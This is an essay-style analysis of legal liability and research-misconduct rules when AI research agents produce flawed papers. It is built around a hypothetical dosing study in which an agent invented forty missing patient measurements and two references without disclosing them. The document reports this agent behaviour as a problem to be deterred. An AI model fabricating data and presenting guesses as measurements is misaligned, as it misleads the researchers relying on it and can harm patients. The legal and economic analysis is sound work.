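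University Post's *When does an AI error become research misconduct?* describes two cases involving AI that the Danish Board on Research Misconduct has decided. In May 2025 the board found that Hans Bonde, a former professor at the University of Copenhagen, had committed misconduct by using generative AI to insert ten fictitious passages and references into a manuscript, including a reference to a work by a "John Doe". The journal's editor spotted the problem, and Bonde withdrew the manuscript before publication. The board gave weight to the number of fictitious items and to his experience as a researcher. He disputes the decision and has asked the board to reopen the case.

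The board treated the references as fabricated data, although they were in the introduction. Danish law defines fabrication as the undisclosed construction of data or substitution with fictitious data. Rasmus Grønved Nielsen, a law professor whose opinion Bonde requested, argues that "data" generally means primary sources rather than background literature, which is close to ORI's view. Thomas Riis, another Copenhagen law professor, replies that the documents behind the law require a broad interpretation. A Danish board might therefore treat the dosing paper's two fake references as fabrication, but it would also have to decide whether two background citations were important enough, as the forty values clearly would be.

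In the earlier case, from February 2025, the board found no misconduct, although an application for research funding contained fictitious AI-generated references, which it again called fabrication. This was partly because the researchers hadn't written the sections with the false references and had followed their institution's guidelines for reviewing the application. An operator could try the same defence, since the agent wrote everything, but the researcher and the colleague in the dosing case did no comparable review. Riis and his colleague Morten Rosenmeier also both hold that the researcher is responsible for AI output.

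Denmark's approach seems better suited to research agents because an operator gains less by staying ignorant. An experienced researcher might even be more at fault for not knowing the risks. The disadvantage is that, for now, researchers have to guess how much checking a board will expect of them. Riis accepts that nobody can draw the line precisely in advance and expects it to emerge from a series of decisions.

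Swedish law also requires intent or gross negligence. In 2026 the national committee on research misconduct dismissed a case against Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, whose book *The AI Paradox* allegedly contained hallucinated references and other signs of AI use. Dignum denied that any reference was fabricated and said that she had made "ordinary editing mistakes", according to Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026). An ordinary editing mistake falls well short of gross negligence, so the dismissal needn't mean that every reference was correct. It also doesn't establish whether an AI system produced the disputed ones.

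### What the university has to investigate and keep

Under Part 93, an allegation warrants an inquiry if it falls within the definition of misconduct, concerns research that the Public Health Service supported, and is credible and specific enough for the university to identify possible evidence. The hospital's letter about forty missing measurements would easily meet all three conditions.

The pharmacologist's complaint concerns two nonexistent references. If background citations aren't data, the complaint doesn't describe fabrication, and the university could close the matter without looking at the dataset. That would be unfortunate, because fake references suggest that the rest of a paper may also be unreliable. A sensible research integrity officer would ask about the data anyway, but ORI's reading of the regulation doesn't clearly require it.

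Once an inquiry begins, the university has to do several things:

- notify the researcher in writing, at the start or earlier;
- secure all the research records and other evidence it needs;
- finish within 90 days, or explain in its report why it took longer;
- record any potential evidence of honest error.

The university can close the case at this stage if it decides that the error was honest. It can find someone guilty of misconduct only after a full investigation, which must finish within 180 days unless the university obtains an extension. During the investigation, it must pursue all significant leads and may add other people to the case. Before the process ends, it can also warn a journal that published data may be unreliable, so confidentiality doesn't justify letting the hospital's doctors keep relying on the paper.

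When an agent did the work, finding the evidence may be the hardest task. The regulation lists raw data, processed data and laboratory notebooks as research records, but the list isn't exhaustive, so an agent's logs could count too. But Ankura notes that ORI doesn't specify which AI-generated materials to retain. Evidence may be in a browser session, on a personal laptop or with the AI provider, and some of it may disappear before anyone complains. The University of Arizona tells its researchers to keep every chat log. HHS generally allows allegations about conduct up to six years old, so it would be prudent to keep an agent's code and logs for at least that long.

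Part 93 gives researchers only a limited incentive to save an agent's logs. Destroying records after learning of an allegation is evidence of misconduct if the researcher did it intentionally or knowingly. So is claiming to have records and refusing to hand them over. An operator who never saved the logs has done neither. HHS leaves universities free to draw conclusions against a researcher in other circumstances, and a committee might reasonably do so if the researcher had turned off logging. It would have much weaker grounds if the agent's service had deleted its history automatically after a month.

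### People and companies outside the rules

Part 93 applies to biomedical and behavioural research that the Public Health Service supports, and NSF's rules apply to work connected with NSF. If a charity had paid for the dosing study, neither would cover it. The university could still investigate under its own policy, but ORI would have no role.

Universities can also punish conduct that the federal definition omits. HHS confirms that a university can reach its own decision under its own standards even without an ORI finding. In September 2026, for example, Dartmouth College's president asked a committee to examine how the provost, Santiago Schnell, had used AI in his publications. Dartmouth's *Review of Concerns Regarding AI Use by Provost Santiago Schnell* (2026) concluded that he had used AI to make meaningful changes to his writing, contrary to at least one publication's rules, had failed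 to disclose it to a national newspaper, and hadn't been forthcoming about it. The review also found that he had fallen short of the college's own codes of conduct.

The committee reached these conclusions without AI detectors. International Business Times UK's *Ivy League Official Who Warned Against AI Cheating Resigns After Investigation* (2026) reports that the committee wasn't applying the college's formal complaint procedures and recommended no discipline, but that Schnell resigned. His case concerned undisclosed help with writing, which is much less serious than invented patient data, so it suggests that the unknowing operator, and even the colleague who signed without reading, could face consequences, though it is largely up to the university whether to pursue them.

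A company can fall under Part 93 if it takes federal health research money, because HHS's definition of an institution includes companies as well as universities. Organisations that receive such money through another grant holder must file their own assurances with ORI. Part 93 does not cover a company that pays for its own research. It presumably does not cover a developer that only sells an agent to a funded laboratory either, since the developer receives a customer's payment and not a research grant. ORI could pursue the researcher over the forty values but would have no obvious way to make the developer explain them.

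Independent operators are even harder to investigate. The high-school student whose paper the Journal of Medical Ethics retracted had no academic employer that could open an investigation. If someone did in earnest what Skuse did as a test, using their own money and invented data, no federal research agency or university would have a duty to open an inquiry. The journal could retract the paper, but it couldn't seize the operator's laptop or make them hand over the agent's logs.

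## Who can be made to pay for the harm?

A court, unlike a journal, can order an operator to hand over an agent's logs and order somebody to pay. Suppose the dose recommended in the dosing paper is too high, and a patient at the hospital that adopted it has a serious bleed. The patient needs more treatment and loses wages. The hospital has to call back everyone who received the new dose, and the funder has paid for a worthless study.

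The patient would probably sue the hospital first. Hospitals owe a duty of care to their patients, and changing a dose because of one paper may itself be careless. The patient or the hospital might also sue the two authors, the university, the journal and the developer. Most of the relevant cases are American, and the details vary by state.

### Negligence and the unknown reader

To win a negligence claim against the researcher, the patient has to prove four things:

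1. Duty: the law required the researcher to take care not to harm people like the patient.
2. Breach: the researcher took less care than a reasonable researcher would have.
3. Causation: the patient would have escaped injury if the researcher had taken care, and the connection isn't too remote.
4. Damage: the patient suffered a kind of harm that the law compensates.

Breach would be fairly easy to prove, because counting the missing values takes a few minutes and ICMJE tells authors to check AI output before they submit. A federal misconduct finding depends on whether the researcher knew that agents invent data. The patient would not have to prove this, because the test for negligence is what a reasonable person in the researcher's position would have done.

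Causation is harder to prove. If a proper reanalysis recommends the same dose, the forty invented values didn't cause the bleed, however careless the researcher was. The two nonexistent studies probably didn't cause it either. The colleague has a better defence than the researcher, because even a critical reading of the manuscript wouldn't have exposed the forty values. Both authors would also blame the hospital for acting on a single paper. That might reduce what they have to pay, but recommending a dose in a medical paper more or less invites hospitals to use it.

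The patient has a bodily injury, whereas the hospital has only lost money. Lawyers call a financial loss pure economic loss when it doesn't follow from injury to the claimant's own body or property, and courts seldom award damages for it in cases of ordinary negligence. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to hold careless accountants liable in negligence to a lender that had relied on a balance sheet they had certified. Chief Judge Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

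The main exception is negligent misrepresentation, in which somebody carelessly supplies false information and another person reasonably relies on it. When the loss is economic, American courts usually limit this claim to a small group whom the supplier meant to guide. If the hospital had hired the researcher to work out the dose, it would have a good claim. A researcher who publishes for anyone to read would probably not be liable to the hospital.

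As written, the rule for physical injury is more generous. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, someone who carelessly gives false information can be liable for physical harm to third parties they should expect it to endanger. Patients whose doctors read medical journals seem to qualify. But courts have been reluctant to apply rules like this to published work.

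### Mushrooms and premature infants

In 1988 two people became critically ill and needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. They sued Putnam, the American publisher, which had bought finished copies from a British firm and had neither written nor edited the text. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Putnam in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). It held that a publisher has no duty to investigate whether its books are accurate. It also held that the ideas in a book aren't a product, so the stricter rules for defective products don't apply to them.

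This makes the journal a poor target for a lawsuit. A journal checks more than Putnam did, since it edits papers and has them reviewed. But the judges cited an earlier case in which a nursing student tried a remedy from a nursing textbook, was injured, and lost against the publisher. They accepted that a publisher can take on a duty voluntarily, and gave the example of the magazine Good Housekeeping, which had examined a product and given it a seal of approval. A journal that promised readers it had checked the raw data behind every paper might be in a similar position, but ordinary peer review promises much less. *Winter* doesn't settle whether a journal is liable if it learns about the forty gaps and leaves the paper up for months without a warning.

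Authors are less safe. The mushroom book's authors weren't defendants, and the legal website Justia summarises the case as leaving authors open to liability for misrepresentations. But the judges declined to extend negligence to "the ideas and expression contained in a book", and the researcher's lawyer would cite that in defence.

A later case is much closer to the dosing paper. ONY and Chiesi sold competing drugs for premature infants with breathing problems. Chiesi paid for a study of infants who had already been treated, and a journal published it in 2011. The study associated ONY's drug with a 49.6 per cent greater likelihood of death than Chiesi's. ONY sued the authors, sponsors and publishers for false advertising and related wrongs. It argued that the authors had deliberately omitted data on how long the infants stayed in hospital, which would have shown that the two groups differed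 before treatment.

Another federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, dismissed the claims in *ONY, Inc. v. Cornerstone Therapeutics, Inc.* (2013). The judges accepted that scientific conclusions are, in principle, true or false, but treated disputed conclusions more like opinions because scientists are better placed than courts to settle them. The ruling protects authors who draw conclusions from non-fraudulent data, describe their data and methods accurately, and address a question on which scientists legitimately disagree.

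The dosing paper doesn't meet these conditions, because it describes forty guesses as measurements. That description is inaccurate even if, as the researcher could argue, the data weren't fraudulent because no person meant to deceive anyone. The court's reasoning also supports this view. Other scientists can judge a conclusion if they know what data and methods produced it, but the judges noted that even experts wouldn't easily detect falsified data. Numbers made up by an agent are just as hard to detect as numbers made up by a person.

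But losing this protection doesn't make the researcher liable. ONY was a competitor suing over lost business, and the patient would still have to establish a duty of care. The Digital Media Law Project's *Distinguishing Fact from Opinion* objects that the ONY decision further muddled the line between fact and opinion. Morrison, in *Fifth Circuit Clarifies the Law on False Advertising Involving “Scientific Debates”*, thinks the central holding was sound but the language too sweeping, and points to *Eastman Chemical v. PlastiPure* (2014), in which a different appeals court later allowed liability for scientific claims a company made in advertising to customers. A drug company that turned the dosing paper into a sales brochure might therefore be easier to sue than the person who wrote the paper.

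### The university, and what "agent" means in law

Under vicarious liability, an employer usually has to pay for harm caused by an employee's negligence at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Universities employ people to do research, so if the researcher is liable to the patient, the university probably is too, and it is far more likely to have the money. But if the researcher isn't liable, for example because they owed the patient no duty, the university isn't vicariously liable either. Public universities in the United States may also have immunity from some lawsuits.

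Vicarious liability doesn't extend to software. In law, an agent is a person who acts on someone else's behalf and under their control. A research agent isn't a legal person, so it can't be an agent in this sense or commit a wrong of its own. The Restatement (Third) of Agency describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". On this view, the researcher, like someone who uses a faulty calculator, is liable only for their own carelessness.

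This leaves a gap that doesn't exist with human research assistants. If a university employs an assistant who carelessly enters forty wrong values, it may have to pay even if the researcher supervised the assistant well. If an agent enters them and the researcher checks its work with reasonable care but misses the errors, no employee has been negligent, so the patient has no negligence claim against the researcher and no vicarious claim against the university. The gap doesn't affect the dosing case, because the researcher barely looked at the paper. It would matter more for operators who check their agents' work, particularly as agents' mistakes become harder to find.

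The patient could also argue that the university itself was negligent if it knew that the agent invented data but gave it to staff without warning them or setting any rules for its use. The patient would still need to prove that the university owed them a duty of care and that its negligence caused the harm.

### Are the agent's words the operator's words?

The researcher might argue that the agent made the false statements and that nobody else should answer for them. Air Canada made a similar argument in a small-claims case. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told Moffatt to buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. That was wrong, and another page on the airline's website gave the correct rule. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for information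 from its chatbot.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot and ordered it to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot.

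The reasoning about the chatbot seems right, and it would apply even more clearly to the dosing paper, because the researcher put their own name on the agent's text and submitted it, whereas Air Canada left the chatbot to talk to customers by itself. Sookman (2024) considers *Moffatt v. Air Canada* an incremental step from earlier cases on pre-programmed tools.

The decision helps the hospital and the patient less with the other parts of the claim. Rivers found a duty of care because Moffatt was the airline's customer, but the researcher has no such relationship with the hospital or the patient. He also thought Moffatt could reasonably trust the chatbot without checking another page, whereas a court would probably expect more of a hospital pharmacist reading a single study. The decision also carries little authority. In a message to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024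 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem only superficially.

### Is the agent a product?

If the agent counts as a product, the patient may have a claim against its developer. Manufacturers can be liable for injuries from defective products even if nobody proves they were careless. American law recognises three kinds of defect: a manufacturing fault in a particular item, an unsafe design, and inadequate warnings. The patient would probably argue that the agent's design is unsafe because it fills gaps without recording that it has done so.

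*Winter* held that product liability doesn't cover the ideas in a book, but it didn't rule out software. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, and the judges compared those charts to a compass. They suggested that software that "fails to yield the result for which it was designed" might also count as a product. A research agent looks more like a compass than the paper it writes, which is closer to the mushroom book in *Winter*.

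A federal judge in Florida drew a similar line in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother had sued the maker of a chatbot app that her fourteen-year-old son had used before he killed himself. The judge let product liability claims proceed over defects in the app, but not over the ideas or expression in its conversations. This was an early ruling by a trial judge and doesn't bind other courts.

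OpenAI is contesting the point in the same state. In October 2026 it asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. One of the plaintiffs, whose husband died in the attack, says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her argument that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company's conduct. These are the parties' arguments, not rulings.

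In a pending California case, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, as Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports. If he wins, the patient in the dosing case could use the result, but the pastor's case is simpler because he used ChatGPT himself. The agent's error reached the patient through a researcher who should have checked the numbers, a journal, and a hospital that chose to change its dose, and the developer would blame all three.

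Congress could settle some of this. Around the end of September 2026, several senators from both parties called for holding the makers and users of advanced AI models civilly and criminally liable, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They were mainly concerned with misuse and cyberattacks, so such a law might not cover an ordinary research error.

### The European rules on defective products

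European law is clearer. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet, and treats its developers as manufacturers. A manufacturer is liable even if it was not at fault, provided that its product is less safe than people are entitled to expect and this causes certain kinds of damage. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to put the directive into national law. The directive covers only products placed on the market after that date, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains, so an agent already on sale would generally remain under the 1985 directive.

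According to its preamble, the new directive also excludes information, such as the contents of media files and e-books, because information isn't a product. The dosing paper is therefore not a defective product, but the agent that produced it may be. A developer would argue that the patient's injury came from information in the paper, and the patient would reply that the software malfunctioned when it made up measurements. The patient's argument seems better, since the directive recognises that software can cause damage "through its execution", but no court has decided a case like this under the new rules.

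Only individual people can claim compensation under the directive, and only for certain losses. If the patient could prove that the agent was defective and caused the injury, the directive would treat the losses from the dosing paper as follows.

| Loss | Would the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| The patient's treatment costs and lost wages | Yes |
| The patient's pain and suffering | Yes, if national law compensates it |
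| The patient's psychological illness | Yes, if medically recognised and certified |
| The hospital's cost of calling patients back | No: the hospital isn't a natural person, and this is pure economic loss |
| The funder's wasted grant | No, for the same reasons |
| Research files that the agent corrupted | No, because the researcher used them professionally |

Several of its rules would help the patient. If the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court presumes the agent was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. The developer can try to rebut these presumptions.

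A developer also can't reduce what it owes the patient by pointing to the researcher's carelessness, because the directive doesn't allow reductions for a third party's acts or omissions. The developer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. That would be difficult to argue about agents that misreport data, because researchers have published studies of the problem for years.

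Sometimes it will be unclear which company to sue. The system that Wehr and colleagues built combined models from five developers. If one of those models caused the defect, the patient could claim from both the company that assembled the system and the company that made the model. Each would be liable for the full amount, and they could then dispute how to divide it. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, expect research tasks to pass between people and agents at different institutions, which would make the source of an error even harder to trace. The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a university group gave away its agent on those terms, the patient would have no claim against the group under these rules.

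The directive does little about operators. A researcher who only uses a commercial agent isn't its manufacturer, so a claim against them depends on national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year. European patients therefore lack the kind of help with claims against careless operators that their fairly strong new rights give them against developers.

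### How contracts move the cost back to the operator

Developers use their terms of service to pass risk to their customers. OpenAI's terms of December 2024 for users outside Europe are a good example:

- Users had to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, before using or sharing it.
- They could not use output about a person to make medical or other important decisions about that person.
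- OpenAI offered the service "as is", without promising that it would be accurate.
- OpenAI limited its total liability to $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months, whichever was greater.
- A business or organisation had to indemnify OpenAI, which means covering its costs if somebody else sued over the customer's use of the service.

If the researcher had used an agent on these terms, they would have little chance of recovering their own losses from the developer. The developer could answer that the researcher had agreed to check the output and didn't.

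The cap doesn't apply to the patient, who never agreed to any terms. But the indemnity can still determine who pays in the end. Suppose the university bought the agent under an enforceable indemnity, and a court orders the developer to pay the patient a million dollars. The developer could then claim the million from the university. The European directive forbids contracts that limit a developer's liability toward the injured person, but it doesn't forbid a customer from agreeing to repay the developer afterwards. National law would determine whether such an agreement is enforceable.

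Warnings can also help a developer against people who aren't its customers. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned users that output could be wrong and the journalist hadn't believed the claim. The hospital had no such warning. By the time it read the dosing paper, only two researchers' names were on it, which gave the hospital more reason to trust the numbers.

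### Public money

If the US government paid for the study, it can seek compensation much more easily than the patient can. The False Claims Act makes people and organisations liable for knowingly submitting false claims for federal money, or knowingly making false statements material to such claims. The government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each claim. A whistleblower can sue on its behalf and usually receives 15 to 30 per cent of the proceeds.

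"Knowingly" has three meanings in the Act:

- actual knowledge that the information is false;
- deliberate ignorance of whether it is true;
- reckless disregard of whether it is true.

Under the False Claims Act, the government doesn't have to prove an intent to defraud. Deliberate ignorance, which isn't in the federal misconduct rules, would cover a researcher who refused to open the agent's log. Reckless disregard covers someone who knows of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that a claim is false and submits it anyway, as the Supreme Court explained in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023). The Court didn't decide whether the Act also covers people who weren't aware of the risk but should have been because it was so obvious. The answer would decide the case of an operator who had never heard of agents inventing data.

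Publishing the dosing paper isn't itself a claim for money, so the researcher would have to use the paper in one, for example by reporting the result to NIH in a progress report or citing it in an application to renew the grant. The false result would also have to be material, meaning capable of influencing the government's decision to pay. An invented finding about the best dose would probably be material, while two fake background references might not be.

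Research institutions have paid large sums under this Act. In 2019 Duke University agreed to pay $112.5 million to settle allegations that it had submitted grant applications and progress reports containing data that a laboratory technician had falsified or fabricated. The whistleblower, a former colleague of the technician, received $33.75 million. In December 2025 the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute agreed to pay $15 million over NIH-funded research, after a whistleblower, the biologist Sholto David, identified misrepresented and duplicated images in its researchers' papers. David received about $2.6 million.

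Neither case went to trial or involved an autonomous agent, so they don't establish how a court would treat one. But they do show that an institution may have to pay for false data that its leaders didn't produce. David worked from published images, which suggests that outsiders may be able to catch an agent's errors too. The forty values leave no such trace in the paper, however, so a whistleblower would probably need access to the hospital's records or the agent's files.

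Whistleblowers can't use the Act to sue a university that is legally part of a state government, because the Supreme Court held in 2000 that a state isn't a "person" they can sue under it. The patient also gets none of the money, which goes to the government and the whistleblower.

### Should liability follow control?

Cohen Ganot (2025), in *Scientific Muse and Misuse*, proposes a single test for authorship and liability, based on who controls the work. Copyright gives an author control over how others use the work. Tort law, which covers negligence and defective products, imposes duties on people whose control lets them prevent harm. Cohen Ganot argues that whoever enjoys an author's rights should generally also bear the liability. Because an AI system can't bear liability but its developer can, a developer whose system contributed substantially to a paper might be both a co-author and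 liable for it, depending on how much control the developer had.

The article's main example is an MIT project that used AI to search for antibiotics against MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium. The team trained a model on about 39,000 compounds, then used it to screen 12 million more and tested promising ones in the laboratory. The published paper doesn't list an AI company as an author. Cohen Ganot considers this unfair to the researchers, who would have to answer for errors in predictions they didn't fully control. Cohen Ganot also argues that a company could meet ICMJE's four authorship criteria, because its model can contribute to the analysis, other models can help revise the work, and the company can approve the paper, implicitly if necessary, and accept responsibility for it.

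One argument for the proposal is that courts already ask who was in the best position to prevent harm, and developers control some things that operators don't. The dosing paper's researcher, for example, couldn't retrain the agent to leave gaps empty. Making developers share the cost would also be fairer than making the researcher pay for everything. Cohen Ganot adds that a company shouldn't be able to take an author's rights and then sign away the liability, and that courts should be willing to cancel contracts that try to do this.

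But the antibiotic study is a poor example. According to the article, the MIT researchers trained the model, examined how it made its predictions and tested those predictions in the laboratory, so it is hard to see which outside company had the control that would make it a co-author. A commercial research agent would be a better example, because its developer trains it and its operator may know little about how it works.

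The developer and the researcher who runs the agent control different parts of the work, so control doesn't identify one responsible party. The developer decides how the agent generally handles missing data. The researcher decides which records to give it, whether to check the results and whether to submit the paper. Under existing law, each can be liable for their own part, the developer for a defective product and the researcher for negligence. Neither claim requires the developer to be an author.

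Authorship and liability are less closely connected than the article suggests. Much of its evidence comes from journals and universities that tell authors to take responsibility for their work. That kind of accountability doesn't by itself give an injured patient a right to money. *ONY* protects some authors from having to pay, while the European directive can make developers pay even if they aren't authors. The article also uses the Baltimore affair to argue that co-authors answer for one another, but Baltimore lost a university presidency rather than a lawsuit, and the article wrongly describes Imanishi-Kari as having committed misconduct.

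Linking liability to an author's rights would also let developers avoid it easily. Cohen Ganot notes that many AI companies already choose not to claim copyright in their systems' output. Those companies could avoid liability without changing what they do. Operators could avoid it too, because the article would hold researchers liable for an AI model's predictions only when they have sufficient control over the model. A researcher who let the agent do everything and read only the abstract could claim to have had very little control. A better test would consider the control that each party could reasonably have exercised, which in the researcher's case includes comparing the agent's dataset with the hospital's records. But that is close to asking whether the researcher was negligent, which a court can determine without deciding who the authors are.

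## When is it worth an operator's while to check?

Courts, universities and journals usually act after an operator has skipped the checks. Their penalties can improve later papers only if the prospect of being penalized makes checking worth an operator's while. The standard economic approach, set out in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968), assumes that people break a rule if they expect to gain more from doing so than from using their time in other ways. Becker meant this to cover traffic violations and tax evasion as well as robbery, so applying it to unchecked papers is reasonable.

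The model assumes that the operator cares only about the penalty. Many researchers also check because they want to be right, or would be ashamed to be wrong. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, accept that guilt and other people's disapproval can partly replace legal penalties. The model sets these motives aside because penalties matter most for operators who don't respond to them.

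### The basic calculation

The operator's decision depends on five quantities:

- c is the cost of checking a paper, in hours of work.
- p0 is the chance of a serious flaw if the operator doesn't check.
- p1 is the chance of a serious flaw if they do.
- q is the chance that somebody detects a flaw and the operator is penalised for it.
- S is the sanction, measured as the hours of work the operator would give up to avoid it.

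An operator who doesn't check expects to lose p0 × q × S. One who checks spends c and still expects to lose p1 × q × S, because checking doesn't catch everything. Checking is the cheaper option if

c < (p0 − p1) × q × S

Suppose checking takes 10 hours and lowers the chance of a flaw from 0.30 to 0.05. If the chance of detection is 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.25 × 0.05 × S, so the sanction S has to exceed 800 hours, or about 20 weeks of full-time work. If the chance of detection is 0.5, S only has to exceed 80 hours.

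| Chance of detection (q) | Sanction needed to make checking worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0.016 | 2,500 hours |
| 0.05 | 800 hours |
| 0.10 | 400 hours |
| 0.50 | 80 hours |
| 1.00 | 40 hours |

The lowest of these detection rates may be the most realistic. When Topaz and colleagues published their study of fabricated references, journals had corrected or retracted only 1.6 per cent of the affected papers. That share may rise, but invented data are harder to spot than invented references. Operators also act on their own estimate of the chance of detection, which could be too high or too low.

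Checking is worthwhile for society at a much lower level of harm than for the operator. On these numbers, it takes 40 hours of checking to prevent one flawed paper, so society benefits if a flawed paper would take up more than 40 hours of other people's time. Recalling patients because of the dosing paper would alone take far longer than that. To give the operator the same incentive to check as society has, Polinsky and Shavell's formula sets the sanction at the harm divided by the chance of detection. For a harm of 40 hours, the sanction is 800 hours at a detection rate of 0.05 and 80 hours at 0.5, the same thresholds as before.

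The operator can do some checks and skip others. Suppose that counting the missing values takes six minutes and lowers the chance of a flaw by 5 percentage points. Even with a detection rate of 0.05, that check is worth doing if the sanction exceeds 40 hours. Weak enforcement may therefore be enough to make operators do the quick checks, but not the slow ones, such as tracing each value to a patient's record.

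### Catching more people or punishing them harder

In the formula, doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the sanction if operators are risk neutral, meaning that they care only about the average outcome. Becker notes that people with judicial experience commonly think certainty of punishment matters more than severity, and shows that in this model this is true only if offenders prefer risk. Risk-averse people respond more to severity. Researchers with a career to protect may well be risk averse, which is an argument for harsh penalties.

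The case for better detection is stronger when the sanction has a ceiling. Suppose the harshest sanction a journal and a university can impose would take up 400 hours of the operator's time. At a detection rate of 0.05, checking saves an expected 5 hours but takes 10, so the operator won't check. The sanction can't be raised any further, but raising the detection rate above 0.10 would change the decision. The second year of a publishing ban may also matter less to the operator than the first. Polinsky and Shavell point out that people can care less about the later years of a prison sentence than about the first. Detection also has a benefit that the formula omits, because somebody who finds the forty invented values can warn the hospital.

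Better detection does more than harsher penalties when sanctions are near their ceiling, when operators are inclined to take risks, or when finding the flaw early prevents harm. Harsher penalties do more when operators are cautious and sanctions can still be raised. They are also cheaper, because detection costs money. Becker thinks this helps to explain why governments in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries often caught few offenders and punished them severely. Publishers with too few moderators are tempted to do something similar.

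### A hundred papers and one ban

Suppose an operator submits 100 unchecked papers before anyone examines the first, and the sanction is a ban like arXiv's. If each detected flaw brought a separate sanction, the operator would expect to lose 100 × 0.30 × 0.05 × S, or 1.5 S. But a second ban would add nothing to the first, so the operator can lose at most S.

The chance that somebody detects at least one flaw is 1 − 0.985^100, or about 78 per cent, so the expected penalty is 0.78 S. The first unchecked paper adds 0.015 S to the expected penalty, while the hundredth adds only about 0.0034 S, less than a quarter as much, because an earlier paper will probably have triggered the ban already.

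Checking all 100 papers would take 1,000 hours and lower the chance of a ban to 22 per cent. That's worthwhile only if the operator would lose more than about 1,790 hours to a ban, whereas the threshold for a single paper is 800 hours. Checking only some of the papers never minimizes the operator's expected loss, because the unchecked ones can still lead to a ban.

Better detection doesn't help here and can make matters worse. At a detection rate of 0.5, a ban is almost certain if the operator checks nothing and still 92 per cent likely if they check everything. Checking is then worthwhile only if the operator would lose at least about 12,600 hours to a ban. The operator might instead submit fewer papers, or submit the whole batch and accept the ban.

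Polinsky and Shavell use the term marginal deterrence for penalties that rise with the harm, so that someone who is going to break a rule still has a reason to do less damage. A single ban gives an operator no such reason. A separate sanction for each flawed paper would bring the threshold back to 800 hours. Limits on how quickly anyone can submit would also help, because an early ban would then block the rest of the operator's run. Even a ban that deters no one keeps out the banned operator's next hundred papers, at least until they find another name to submit under.

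### Operators with little to lose

Even if somebody detects every flaw, checking is worth an operator's while only if the sanction would be worse for them than losing 40 hours. Some operators don't have that much to lose. A retraction may mean very little to someone who has no academic job and doesn't want one, and on these numbers no improvement in detection would make such an operator check.

Lawyers call people who can't pay what a court orders "judgment proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm. They will treat the risk as one of losing $30,000, because that's all a court can take. Someone with few enough assets will take no care at all. Liability insurance doesn't solve this, since a person with $30,000 would be paying mostly for cover against losses they would never have to bear.

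If the operator has an employer, a court or funder can penalise the employer instead. Polinsky and Shavell argue that an employer that faces the full expected cost of the harm will supervise its staff properly. A university could supervise the researcher in the dosing case, but an independent operator has no employer. Another option is to require everyone to put up a deposit or buy insurance before submitting. Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that such requirements can shut out people with few assets who ought to be allowed to take part. In research, they could exclude careful scientists at poor universities.

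Penalising operators for skipping checks may be more practical than waiting for a flaw. Polinsky and Shavell compare fining a company for storing chemicals in a substandard tank with fining it after the tank ruptures. The first fine can be smaller, because most substandard tanks don't rupture. Suppose an editor asks one operator in 20 for evidence that they checked the paper, and sanctions those who have none. The threshold falls from 800 hours to 200, because an operator who skipped the checks can now be sanctioned even if the paper is sound. Checking would still not be worthwhile for an operator with only 40 hours to lose, unless the editor asked at least a quarter of operators.

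### Effort goes where the penalties are

In the model so far, all flaws are equally easy to detect. Suppose an hour spent checking the references and an hour spent checking the data each lower the chance of a flaw by 5 percentage points, but readers and software catch 90 per cent of fake references and only 2 per cent of invented measurements. If the sanction is the same for both, the hour spent on references reduces the operator's expected penalty by 45 times as much. In the dosing paper, the operator would probably remove the two fake studies first, even though the forty values could injure a patient.

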